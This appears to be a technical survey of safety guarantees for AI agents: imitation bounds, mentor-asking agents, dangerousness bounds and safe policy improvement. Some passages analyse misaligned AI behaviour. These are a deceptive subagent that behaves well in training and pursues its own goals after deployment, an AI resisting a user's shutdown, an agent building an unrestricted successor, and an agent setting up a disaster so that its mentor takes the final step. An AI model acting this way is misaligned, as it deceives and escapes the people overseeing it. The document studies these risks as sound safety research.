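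Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments for the opposite view. One, by David Krueger, is close to their own theorem. He suggests that "do X optimally" is often a simpler description than "do X as a human would", so an imitator might learn to optimise. Cohen and Hutter answer that the full dataset shows people not optimising, and that a hypothesis in which people optimise only in special contexts is needlessly complicated. The twins are such hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's answer is compatible with their theorem because the twins have little weight. A plain imitator rarely acts on them, roughly in proportion to their weight, whereas an agent trained for reward seeks them out.

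The argument from deceptive alignment is the hardest of the six to dismiss, because the imitator it describes would pass every test. Hubinger and colleagues made the original argument in 2019 about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and claimed only that the problem might occur. The version for imitation starts from the assumption that a network contains a "subagent", a part with its own goals. The subagent understands that training will alter it if the network predicts badly, so it ensures good predictions during training and pursues its own goals once people rely on the system. In terms of the bound, M would match D in every situation anyone had checked, but M(a)/D(a) would be unbounded after deployment.

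Cohen and Hutter first reply that the subagent has no reason to hold the beliefs this plan requires. It exists only because it helps predict human actions, and for that it can treat its world as one short computation that ends when the prediction is made. Believing in a future in which it could act on Earth adds complexity without improving any prediction. This reply is less convincing for an imitator trained on a wide range of human writing, which includes descriptions of how networks are trained. The subagent then has access to the relevant facts, even if it doesn't need them to make predictions.

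Their other reply is about training. A network that imitates well must contain some part that predicts what the human would do. During training, the subagent can only help by approving that part's output, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore turn the subagent into something that always approves, or reuse its parameters for better predictions. The subagent can't prevent this, because approving is its only safe choice and doesn't stop the updates from changing it.

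If the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the unused ability to fade. They compare this to a network that learned to recognise both pictures and music and was then trained only on pictures. They say this is "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on the design of the network, and they put more trust in arguments that don't. Their case makes deceptive imitators look unlikely, which is very useful to someone choosing between kinds of AI system, but it doesn't give a value for C.

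### Which errors leave a bound

The table gives the largest expected hidden loss of a quantilizer built on a model when there are no hidden gains. The error ε is the total variation distance between D and M, and L is the largest loss any single action can cause. The last column uses k = 2 and q = 0.1.

| What the owner knows about the model | Largest expected hidden loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
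| It is exact | k/q | 20 |
| It never overestimates an action by more than a factor of C | Ck/q | 60 for C = 3 |
| Its error is at most ε, and no loss exceeds L | (k + εL)/q | 22 for ε = 0.001 and L = 200 |
| Its error is at most ε, and losses have no limit | none | unlimited |

A limit on the ratio M(a)/D(a) preserves the bound however bad individual actions are, but a small average error preserves it only if the owner can also cap the loss from a single action. With the error held at 0.001, increasing L from 200 to a million raises the figure from 22 to 10,020.

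The formula with L also shows why a model can be acceptable to sample from but dangerous to optimise against. For plain imitation, q is 1, so the error adds only εL to the expected loss. A quantilizer with q below 1 increases this to εL/q. An agent trained for reward under a loose KL limit may do far worse, because it can concentrate on the few actions where the model is wrong.

Both C and ε have to describe whole courses of action, since ratios multiply from step to step.

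An owner can't establish C by counting, because checking the probability of a one-in-a-billion action takes billions of observations. She needs an argument about how the model works, such as the one for the imitator that asks. If she has no such argument, she can reduce L by limiting what the agent can do. If the trader's broker refuses any order large enough to move the market, overestimating the chance of such an order does no harm.

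## Asking the human before departing from the baseline

An agent that can't tell from its data whether departing from the human's policy is safe can ask the human. Suppose the agent faces two doors that look the same. One leads to a room where it earns a point a day forever, and the other leads to a trap, a room where it earns nothing and can never leave.

If the agent takes the left door with probability p, it loses (1 − p)T points over T days when the left door is the good one, and pT points when the right door is. One of these losses is at least T/2, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half a point a day, however large T is. Experience doesn't help, because the agent can only learn which door is good by going through one, and it can't go back. But if a human who knows the building goes through a door first, the agent can follow her and lose nothing.

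*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example like this to show that no algorithm acting alone can have vanishing regret in every environment. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent regularly starts over. Another approach compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent stuck in the bad room then has no regret, since nothing it could do there would earn more.

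Researchers have designed several agents that ask a mentor instead. The designs differ in what they require of the mentor, what they measure regret against, how fast that regret shrinks and how often the agent has to ask.

### A mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's agent is given the reward for each state but not told which actions lead to which states. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behaviour in it. At every step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor and observes what she does.

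The mentor must never take an action that lowers what can be achieved in the long run. In every state, she must also take one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some fixed ε. Otherwise she can be mediocre. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a short period follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
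2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on its list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If one of them doesn't, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The check keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the mentor takes only safe actions. Delegating also gives the agent information that leaves it less to ask about later. Under the hypothesis it is following, the mentor takes the action with probability above ε, while under some other hypothesis she never does. If she takes it, the agent can rule out the other hypothesis, and if she repeatedly doesn't, the agent loses confidence in the one it was following.

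Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. With a discount factor γ, the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Its regret per step shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). So a horizon 10,000 times as long gives a tenth of the regret per step and ten times as many delegations.

Kosoy's agent can end up performing far better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor picks at random among safe actions, the agent learns to take the best action, whereas an agent that always delegated would never improve.

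The constants are large, however. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound is vacuous until the horizon exceeds about 28 million steps. This threshold grows slightly faster than the sixth power of the number of hypotheses.

Kosoy has also studied an inverse-reinforcement version, in which the agent doesn't know the reward either and must infer it from the mentor's choices. This suits an owner who hasn't written down the goal, but the mentor's choices then have to show what is valuable as well as what is safe.

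### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, remove the severe restriction to a finite list of hypotheses about a finite world. They allow any countable set of world-models, such as all those a computer could simulate, and let the future depend on the entire past. At each step, their agent adds models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold β, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

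This pessimistic agent would seldom try anything new, so it relies on a mentor to show it what is worth doing. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or when that estimate is zero, the lowest possible value.

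Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

Neither result includes a rate. Both also compare the agent with the mentor from the position the agent has reached, so an agent that had already entered a trap could still satisfy them. A separate theorem deals with irreversible mistakes.

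The theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then pays nothing forever. No observation made before E can tell the two worlds apart, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true world's probability. If β is high enough for the twin to stay among the models the agent considers, causing E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause E is at most

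(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world.

These twins are hypotheses about the world, and they make a pessimistic agent safer. The argument about Bayesian imitators involved twins that were hypotheses about the human, and those made an agent less safe because optimisation could exploit them.

The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it. This gives the owner some protection against hidden losses without having to estimate k, provided the disaster has never happened before. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If the twin takes 20 more bits to describe than the true world and w is 0.01, keeping the probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than about one in ten billion. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because it would raise the probability of the true world.

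The theorem limits the chance that the agent takes the last step towards E, but not the chance that E happens. In the coin example, let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause this, but Cohen and Hutter show that it is certain to happen with the agent involved. If β is close enough to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor almost certainly makes the toss that convinces the observer, after the agent has supplied most of the evidence. Similarly, a trading agent could build up a position one order short of a crash and then hand over to the trader, whose usual order would cause the crash.

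### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian reasoning over every computable world is infeasible, so other researchers have replaced it with a measure of similarity. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each situation as a point in an n-dimensional space. They assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the difference in risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer.

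In this model, the payoff in each round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A risk of 0.1% a round becomes a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds T increases, which is much stricter than requiring the average regret to do so.

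The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, including any the owner couldn't have written down.

Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone isn't enough, because in the worst case an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, situations are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and the risks in two situations differ by no more than the distance between them. An adversary can divide the line into about 32,000 zones and choose the safe action separately in each. The agent's questions cover at most about 3% of the zones, and it guesses wrongly in about half of the others. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only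 8 in a million, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent uses such an algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and trains it by asking the mentor at random times. The agent also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

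Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In one dimension, a million rounds give a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions, they give a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions, and reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the method to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe in a world with traps. Regret here is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the agent's total reward, so entering a trap can add to the regret for the rest of the run. Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, again ignoring constants, that is 3% of T in one dimension and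 53% in ten.

The proof uses the earlier type of agent unchanged. Because that agent's guarantee covers every admissible payoff function, the payoffs can represent the chances of moving to particular states. If the agent does almost as well as the mentor on all of these payoff functions, it visits nearly the same states as she would and so earns nearly the same reward. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can do well in an unfamiliar and dangerous world, with an unlimited number of situations and no resets, while needing its mentor less and less.

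However, these agents only learn to predict and imitate the mentor, so they have no means of improving on her if she is mediocre. Both papers also assume that she always does the same thing in the same situation, but the stock trader doesn't.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (April 2026) return to Bayesian reasoning, but instead of searching for the worst plausible world, they change what the agent believes about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has at most 1 to gain from trying something new and up to L to lose. The name "Golden Handcuffs" compares the agent to an employee whose job pays too well to risk.

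The prior covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Most of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It scales this value so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. A mentor takes control in two cases:

- If the best value the agent can predict is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. The agent then checks its prediction again.
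- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and hands over for (ln t) / (6(1 − γ)) steps. This lets it learn what the mentors' strategies earn without experimenting by itself.

Even a small predicted probability of catastrophe can activate the safety trigger. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to activate the trigger.

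The random periods become rare only slowly. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and leaves out the safety trigger.

| Step | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Share of time under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

At each step, the agent's shortfall is how much more the best mentor would expect to earn from that point on, or zero if the agent would do at least as well. Mentors whom the agent almost never picks are excluded from this comparison. The main performance theorem shows that the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T. For any ε above zero, the number of steps with a shortfall of at least ε therefore grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), and the share of such steps shrinks toward zero.

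Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as sublinear regret of order T^(2/3+ε), but their regret sums squared shortfalls, so small ones count for less. A shortfall of 0.1, for example, adds only 0.01. For the ordinary sum of shortfalls, the theorem implies a weaker but still sublinear bound of about T^(5/6).

The bound is also proportional to L². Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum is at most T, and the theorem's bound is lower than T only once T exceeds a multiple of L⁶. With one mentor, L = 999 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this takes about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. The agent might learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

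By contrast, the expected number of steps on which the safety trigger applies has a limit that doesn't grow with time. It is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is again the prior weight of the true environment. In the same example, this is about 7 million steps over the agent's whole life.

The safety theorem measures a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and stops at exactly that moment. A program that stops the first time the market halves in a day is short, whereas most ordinary days have no short description that singles them out. For each such program, the agent's prior includes a world that behaves normally until the program stops and then gives a reward of −L forever. Worlds with shorter programs get more weight, so at a sufficiently novel moment the predicted value falls below −1 and a mentor acts first.

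Suppose K bits are enough to describe a type of event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed but unspecified constant, the agent's own optimising policy never causes an event of that type before a mentor has. The required L doesn't depend on how complicated the true environment is. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this result has no probability of failure.

A larger L also makes the agent wait longer after the event first occurs. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors have to cause the event at least 36 times before the optimising policy can. But each additional bit in the event's description doubles the L required, so it takes 64 times as many steps before the performance bound becomes meaningful.

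No computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks might approximate it, and they call for experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance.

The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. The mechanism that rules out simple new disasters may also rule out outcomes that would take more skill than any mentor has. The agent can still outperform its mentors by making better use of what is familiar, as the coin example shows for its predecessor, but it is unlikely to find a cure that they couldn't.

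The mentors must never cause the bad event themselves, which is a demanding requirement because they take over in situations that other policies created. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

The performance theorem doesn't rule out traps either, because it compares the agent with mentors starting from the agent's current position. An agent that had already ruined its prospects could have a shortfall of zero. Protection against traps therefore comes from the safety theorem, which covers only events simple enough for the chosen L.

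### Comparing the guarantees

The rates leave out constants and logarithms. T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Design | What the mentor must be like | What regret is measured against | How regret shrinks | How often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap; takes a best action with probability above ε | Best policy | (1 − γ)^(1/4) per step | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times |
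| Cohen and Hutter | Matches one of the agent's models; doesn't cause the disaster | Mentor, from the agent's current position | To zero or below, with no rate | Probability goes to zero, with no rate |
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Predictable from similar situations; policy from a learnable class | Mentor, in the same situations | T^(−1/(2n+1)) in total | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times |
| Plaut and colleagues, with reward | The same | Mentor, from the same starting point | T^(−1/(2n+2)) per step | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times |
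| Ebtekar and Cohen | Doesn't cause the disaster | Best mentor, from the agent's current position | T^(−1/3) per step, for squared shortfalls | T^(2/3) steps |

Kosoy's guarantee is the only one measured against the best policy, and it assumes the most about the mentor's competence. The agents of Plaut and colleagues can handle endlessly varied situations, but are designed only to match the mentor. The two pessimistic designs allow almost any environment and can do better than the mentor, but they need far more computation than anyone has.

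### How much more often than the human?

A real mentor sometimes makes dangerous mistakes. Michael Cohen, who co-authored both pessimistic designs, asked Kosoy in an online exchange whether her method could limit how much more often the agent takes an unsafe action than the mentor does. He wanted a limit that holds even when the programmers have no idea how likely the mentor is to make each mistake.

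Kosoy's original agent has no limit on the density ratio, which is the agent's probability of taking an action divided by the mentor's, because it only checks whether the mentor might take the action. If the mentor steps into a certain trap once in a million times, the trap passes the check. An agent following a mistaken hypothesis that favours this action could then take it immediately with probability 1, which gives a density ratio of a million.

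Kosoy replied that her result extends to mentors who take unsafe actions with some probability δ, as long as δ is far smaller than ε, the minimum probability of a best action. The designer has to know both numbers to get the best regret bound. A designer who doesn't know them can assume values that become more lenient as the horizon grows. The assumption eventually becomes true and regret still goes to zero, but nobody can say how long this takes.

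The stock trader would be a poor mentor by this standard. She makes the large bet, her best option, 9% of the time and causes a crash 1% of the time, so δ is a ninth of ε.

For the inverse reinforcement learning version, Kosoy could bound the mentor's chance of an unsafe action in any one round and the agent's chance over the whole horizon. She acknowledged that these bounds relate the two probabilities but do not give a ratio. Cohen pointed out that his own method, which imitates the human and asks for help when plausible models disagree, needs only a guess at the prior weight of the true model, rather than a separate guess for each of possibly infinitely many traps.

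Kosoy attributed the difference to their aims. An imitator only has to reproduce the mentor's behaviour, whereas her agent has to perform almost as well as possible even though the mentor doesn't, which requires stronger assumptions. This also fits the one-shot results, where an agent needs to know more about the hidden reward to improve on the human than to copy the human.

The two theorems about precedent don't give a ratio either. They are strongest when the mentor never causes the event. Once she has caused it often enough, Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem no longer rules out the optimising policy causing it too, and doesn't limit how often the policy causes it afterwards.

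### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

All these guarantees assume that the agent's hypotheses include the correct one. The Bayesian designs need the prior to include the true environment, and the agents of Plaut and colleagues need the mentor's policy to belong to the class they are learning. Kosoy has pointed out that an AI that learns what its user wants, but is too limited to model the user's beliefs accurately, could be capable of causing a catastrophe yet unable to tell that it shouldn't.

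She therefore proposed a second requirement alongside the ordinary regret bound, called a "dangerousness bound". It should hold in every world that meets a few basic assumptions, such as the baseline policy being fairly safe, even if the AI's detailed model is wrong. In such a world the AI may not be useful, but it shouldn't make things much worse than if nobody had run it.

To define the bound, take any event S that the AI can observe. One policy follows the human baseline until S happens, and another follows the AI's learning algorithm until S happens. From then on, both switch to the policy that is best by the user's own lights. The algorithm's dangerousness with respect to S is

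E[utility of baseline until S, then best policy] − E[utility of AI until S, then best policy].

Dangerousness is regret against the baseline, with the same ideal successor taking over in both cases. Including the successor's rewards accounts for lost opportunities. Suppose the human would earn 100 points before S and leave a reserve that the ideal policy could turn into another 1,000. An AI that earns 110 but uses up the reserve is 10 points ahead of the human at S, but its dangerousness is 1,100 − 110 = 990. Kosoy wants the bound to hold for every S, much as her Hippocratic principle applies at every point in a task.

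She gives the example of a user who tries to shut the AI down. The AI could comply, as the baseline does, resist for a while without damaging anything permanently, or do something irreversible to the user to prevent the shutdown. Irreversible harm would make its dangerousness high, and so would resisting for long, because the user would keep losing value. If the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown, an AI with low dangerousness should resist only briefly, if at all.

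A bound of this kind would also let designers use methods they don't fully understand. The AI could produce a formal certificate of safety for each action, and the designers would have to trust only the program that checks the certificates. (Kosoy notes that an untrusted component might still be dangerous in other ways.)

It is unclear whether any useful AI could satisfy the bound. Kosoy argues that one could, because an AI can test its predictions of the user's answers on a random sample of questions. If the predictions keep matching the answers, the AI has evidence about the user's beliefs that doesn't depend on its prior. It could then take only actions that this evidence shows to be safe, and follow the baseline when it has too little evidence.

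Her counterargument is that people change their minds. If the AI has to learn the user's considered opinion by letting them hear a debate, it may become certain how they would answer a question, but in the worst case it can't become certain that no further rebuttal would change that answer.

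## Improving on the baseline when the consequences are uncertain

An agent may know exactly what its owner values and still not know what an unfamiliar action will do. Suppose the trader's owner now sees every consequence she cares about, including the damage from a crash, so no part of the reward is hidden. The agent still has only limited records of what follows each action. The adversary now chooses how the world responds instead of choosing the rewards, and it can pick any model that is plausible given those records.

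Petrik and colleagues have the agent solve

max over S, min over P, of (V_P(S) − V_P(D)).

Here P is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action, and V_P(S) is the expected total reward of policy S if P is correct. This is the game from the general test, with models of the world in place of rewards. For each action in each state, the plausible probabilities lie within some distance of the recorded frequencies, and that distance shrinks with more observations.

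### Comparing both policies in the same model

A two-state example from the same paper shows why it matters to score both policies under one model. In trading terms, suppose the trader picks a broker and then makes her usual investment. The fees are public, and a cheaper broker would save her one point, but nobody knows how the investment will turn out.

| Policy | If the investment does well | If it does badly |
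|---|---|---|
| The trader's | 10 | −10 |
| The same investment through the cheaper broker | 11 | −9 |
| Lead over the trader | 1 | 1 |

The usual test accepts a new policy only if its worst result beats the baseline's best result. Suppose a trader's policy, the baseline, scores 10 under one model and −10 under another, while a new policy scores 11 and −9. The new policy is one point better under both models, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The trader's own policy would fail the same test. Subtracting the baseline's score from the new policy's score within each model cancels the uncertainty that the two policies share.

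The agent might also be able to buy a new fund that would leave the owner with anything from −5 to 15, regardless of how the usual investment performs. An agent that maximised its own worst case would buy the fund, because −5 is better than −9. But if the fund does badly while the trader's investment does well, the agent could end up 15 points behind her. An agent that maximises its smallest lead over the trader switches brokers and keeps the usual investment, so it departs from the baseline only where it knows the effects.

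Many methods lack this flexibility because they accept or reject a policy as a whole. The algorithm in *SNPL* (2025), for instance, returns the baseline unless some new policy's lower confidence bounds are all above zero.

### The guarantee and its cost

If the true transition probabilities are in the plausible set, the agent does at least as well as the baseline. Its shortfall against the best policy is at most the baseline's own shortfall, and also at most

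2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × (average model error along the best policy + average model error along the baseline),

where R_max is the largest reward in a single step. The second limit is often useless. At γ = 0.95 the multiplier is 760 R_max, although no two policies can differ by more than 40 R_max. The limit therefore says nothing once the two errors add up to about 0.05, on a scale where each can reach 2. What remains is the assurance of matching the baseline.

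Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, because the new policy has to do badly and the baseline well under the same model. However, if the agent knows exactly what the baseline's actions do, the baseline's value is a constant, and standard methods find the best policy in polynomial time.

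The approximation treats the model error as zero for every action the baseline takes, which makes the problem easier to solve. The data usually come from the baseline, so its actions tend to be the best understood. In the broker example, the approximation finds the right policy.

Trying to improve on the baseline can also go wrong. Suppose the trader's usual action in a rare kind of market appears to earn 10 but loses 10. She meets such a market once in 100 months, so the mistake costs her little. An agent that took the estimate as exact might steer towards those markets every month.

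In a test modelled on customers using a website, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, whereas an agent that treated the estimated model as accurate could do much worse than the baseline. In the second test, the task was to buy and sell electricity using a battery. The physics of the battery was known and only the price movements were uncertain, which suits a method that departs from the baseline selectively. The approximation did best in most cases, though each result averages only five runs.

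### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) object in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that this approximation has no formal proof. If the baseline takes every action some of the time, as the trader does, the approximation sets every error to zero and so treats the estimated model as exact.

The SPIBB method uses a threshold N, chosen by the designer. If an action was recorded fewer than N times in a given state, the agent takes it there with the same probability as the baseline. The agent gives all the remaining probability to whichever action has the highest value in the estimated model among those recorded at least N times in that state. It then recalculates the value of each action under the new policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

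Suppose that in 100 months of records, the trader bought index funds 50 times, picked stocks 40 times, made the large bet 9 times and caused one crash. With N = 20, the agent copies her probabilities for the bet and the crash, 0.09 and 0.01, and moves the other 0.90 to stock picking. Its true reward is 0.90 × 4 + 0.09 × 10 − 0.01 × 150 = 3.0, compared with her 2.0.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent falls behind the baseline by no more than

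(4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2 × states × actions × 2^states / δ)),

minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts. V_max is the largest possible total reward. (The printed theorem has the logarithm outside the square root, which doesn't fit the paper's other formulas.) An agent that trusts the estimated model everywhere has a similar bound, but there N is the smallest count in the records, which may be zero. Here the designer chooses N, and pays for a high value by copying the baseline more often.

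One of the paper's test problems is a grid with 25 squares and four actions, where the total reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95. At N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of about 128, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing the allowed loss to 0.1 takes about 33 million observations of an action in a state before the agent may depart from the baseline there.

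The method did far better in experiments than this suggests. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and averaged the worst 1% of runs. By that measure, SPIBB matched or beat the baseline, except that it fell slightly below when the threshold was low and the dataset held only ten recorded attempts. An agent that relied on the estimated model beat the baseline on average but sometimes learned disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice and had happened to turn out well.

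On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, trusting the model was safe and worked better, while SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. In a simulated helicopter task that required a neural network, ordinary training on the records produced policies well below the baseline, while a version of SPIBB improved on the baseline.

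A variant lets the agent take a poorly documented action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It usually did better in the experiments, because actions that a competent baseline seldom takes tend to be bad. But the proof no longer applies, and an agent that drops a rare action could miss a large benefit.

### Where baseline bootstrapping stands now

The rule assumes that the agent knows the baseline's probabilities. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) remove this assumption for data collected under human supervision, where nobody has written the baseline down. They estimate the baseline from the data and still prove a guarantee of improvement over the true baseline.

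The main obstacle is still the amount of data required. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the best bound known at the time, which lowers the requirement for the 25-square grid from about 33 million observations to about 13 million. Researchers therefore still set the threshold by hand and calculate the allowed loss afterwards. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the allowed loss was about 41 for a threshold of 200 and 19 for a threshold of 1,000. In a taxi-driving problem, it was about 2,895.

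Engelen and colleagues use known structure to learn more from the same records. If one unknown probability governs several situations, such as the chance of slipping on ice, the agent can pool its observations from all of them. It can also discard actions that no optimal policy would take under any possible probabilities. In some problems these steps reduced the data needed by two orders of magnitude or more. But with pooling, one bad estimate affects many situations at once, and the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB.

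A year later, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the required counts as "prohibitively large", and their experiments use thresholds of 3 and 7. They also note that SPIBB is safe only relative to the baseline, so it copies the baseline's dangerous actions wherever data are scarce.

Their remedy is a "shield" that removes any action whose risk is too high, including from the baseline itself. The designer lists the unsafe states and specifies which transitions are possible. The agent then uses the records to calculate the highest plausible chance that each action leads to an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. In a maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better on average than the typical unshielded run, whatever the size of the dataset. The advantage was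 largest with little data. The shield limits only the risk from the current state onwards, so small risks can still add up over a long task.

Most of these guarantees concern fixed datasets and problems small enough to list every state. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to agents that keep learning and use neural networks to model the world. It proves steady improvement when each update stays close to the current policy. The baseline in this result is the agent's previous policy rather than a human's.

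### When the records leave out the human's reasons

More data may not help if the human acted on information that nobody recorded, a problem statisticians call unobserved confounding. If the trader picked stocks mainly in months when a colleague gave her good advice, her records would make stock picking look better than it would be for an agent without that advice.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for decisions with two options, such as whether to offer a worker job training. It assumes that the unrecorded information raised or lowered the odds of receiving training by at most a factor of Λ. The records then give an interval that contains the average effect of training.

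In a group of workers who look identical on paper, half received training. A third of the trained workers earn 20, a third 30 and a third 40. The untrained workers earn 16, 26 and 36 in the same proportions. Training appears to raise earnings by 4.

| Largest change in the odds (Λ) | Interval for the effect of training |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing unrecorded matters) | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| 2 | −1 to 9 |

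If D(x) and S(x) are the probabilities of training a worker with record x under the baseline and the new policy, the new policy's gain over the baseline for that worker is (S(x) − D(x)) × effect. When the interval for the effect contains zero, the adversary can make any departure from the baseline harmful, so the agent should keep the baseline's decision. The agent should switch to training only if the whole interval is above zero, and away from training only if the whole interval is below zero.

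The best decision again depends on the criterion. Suppose Λ = 2 and the baseline is not to train. Training has the better absolute guarantee, since average earnings would be at least 27.5 with it and could be as low as 23.5 without it. Regret against the best decision also favours training, because training could lose 1 relative to not training, while not training could forgo a gain of 9. Only regret against the baseline favours not training.

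In data from a large American job training programme, a standard method that ignored confounding recommended training for nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for more confounding, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but lower previous earnings.

Someone has to choose Λ, as with the baseline loss bound k. The paper suggests checking how much the odds of training change when the analyst leaves out each recorded characteristic in turn, on the assumption that an unrecorded one matters about as much. This is a reasonable guide, but the records cannot confirm that assumption.

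### Saving up before taking a risk

Some agents have no records of how the alternatives perform and must try them while doing the task. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but must not fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Here one option is the default, with a known average reward μ₀, and the K alternatives have average rewards between 0 and 1.

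At every round t, the agent's total expected reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is the fraction it may lose. Each use of the default earns μ₀ and raises the requirement by only (1 − α)μ₀, so it adds αμ₀ of slack. The agent works as follows:

1. It picks the option with the highest plausible average reward, which favours options it has seldom tried.
2. It calculates the lowest plausible total reward it would have after using that option.
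3. If that total still meets the requirement, it uses the option. Otherwise it uses the default and saves more slack.

An untried option might earn nothing. If the agent has used the default for the first t − 1 rounds, it can try the option in round t only if (t − 1)μ₀ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t, which means t ≥ 1/α. With α = 0.1, it must wait until round 10. If it still can't rule out a reward of zero after that trial, it must wait until round 20 for the next, and so on. At the start, therefore, at most a fraction α of its choices are experiments.

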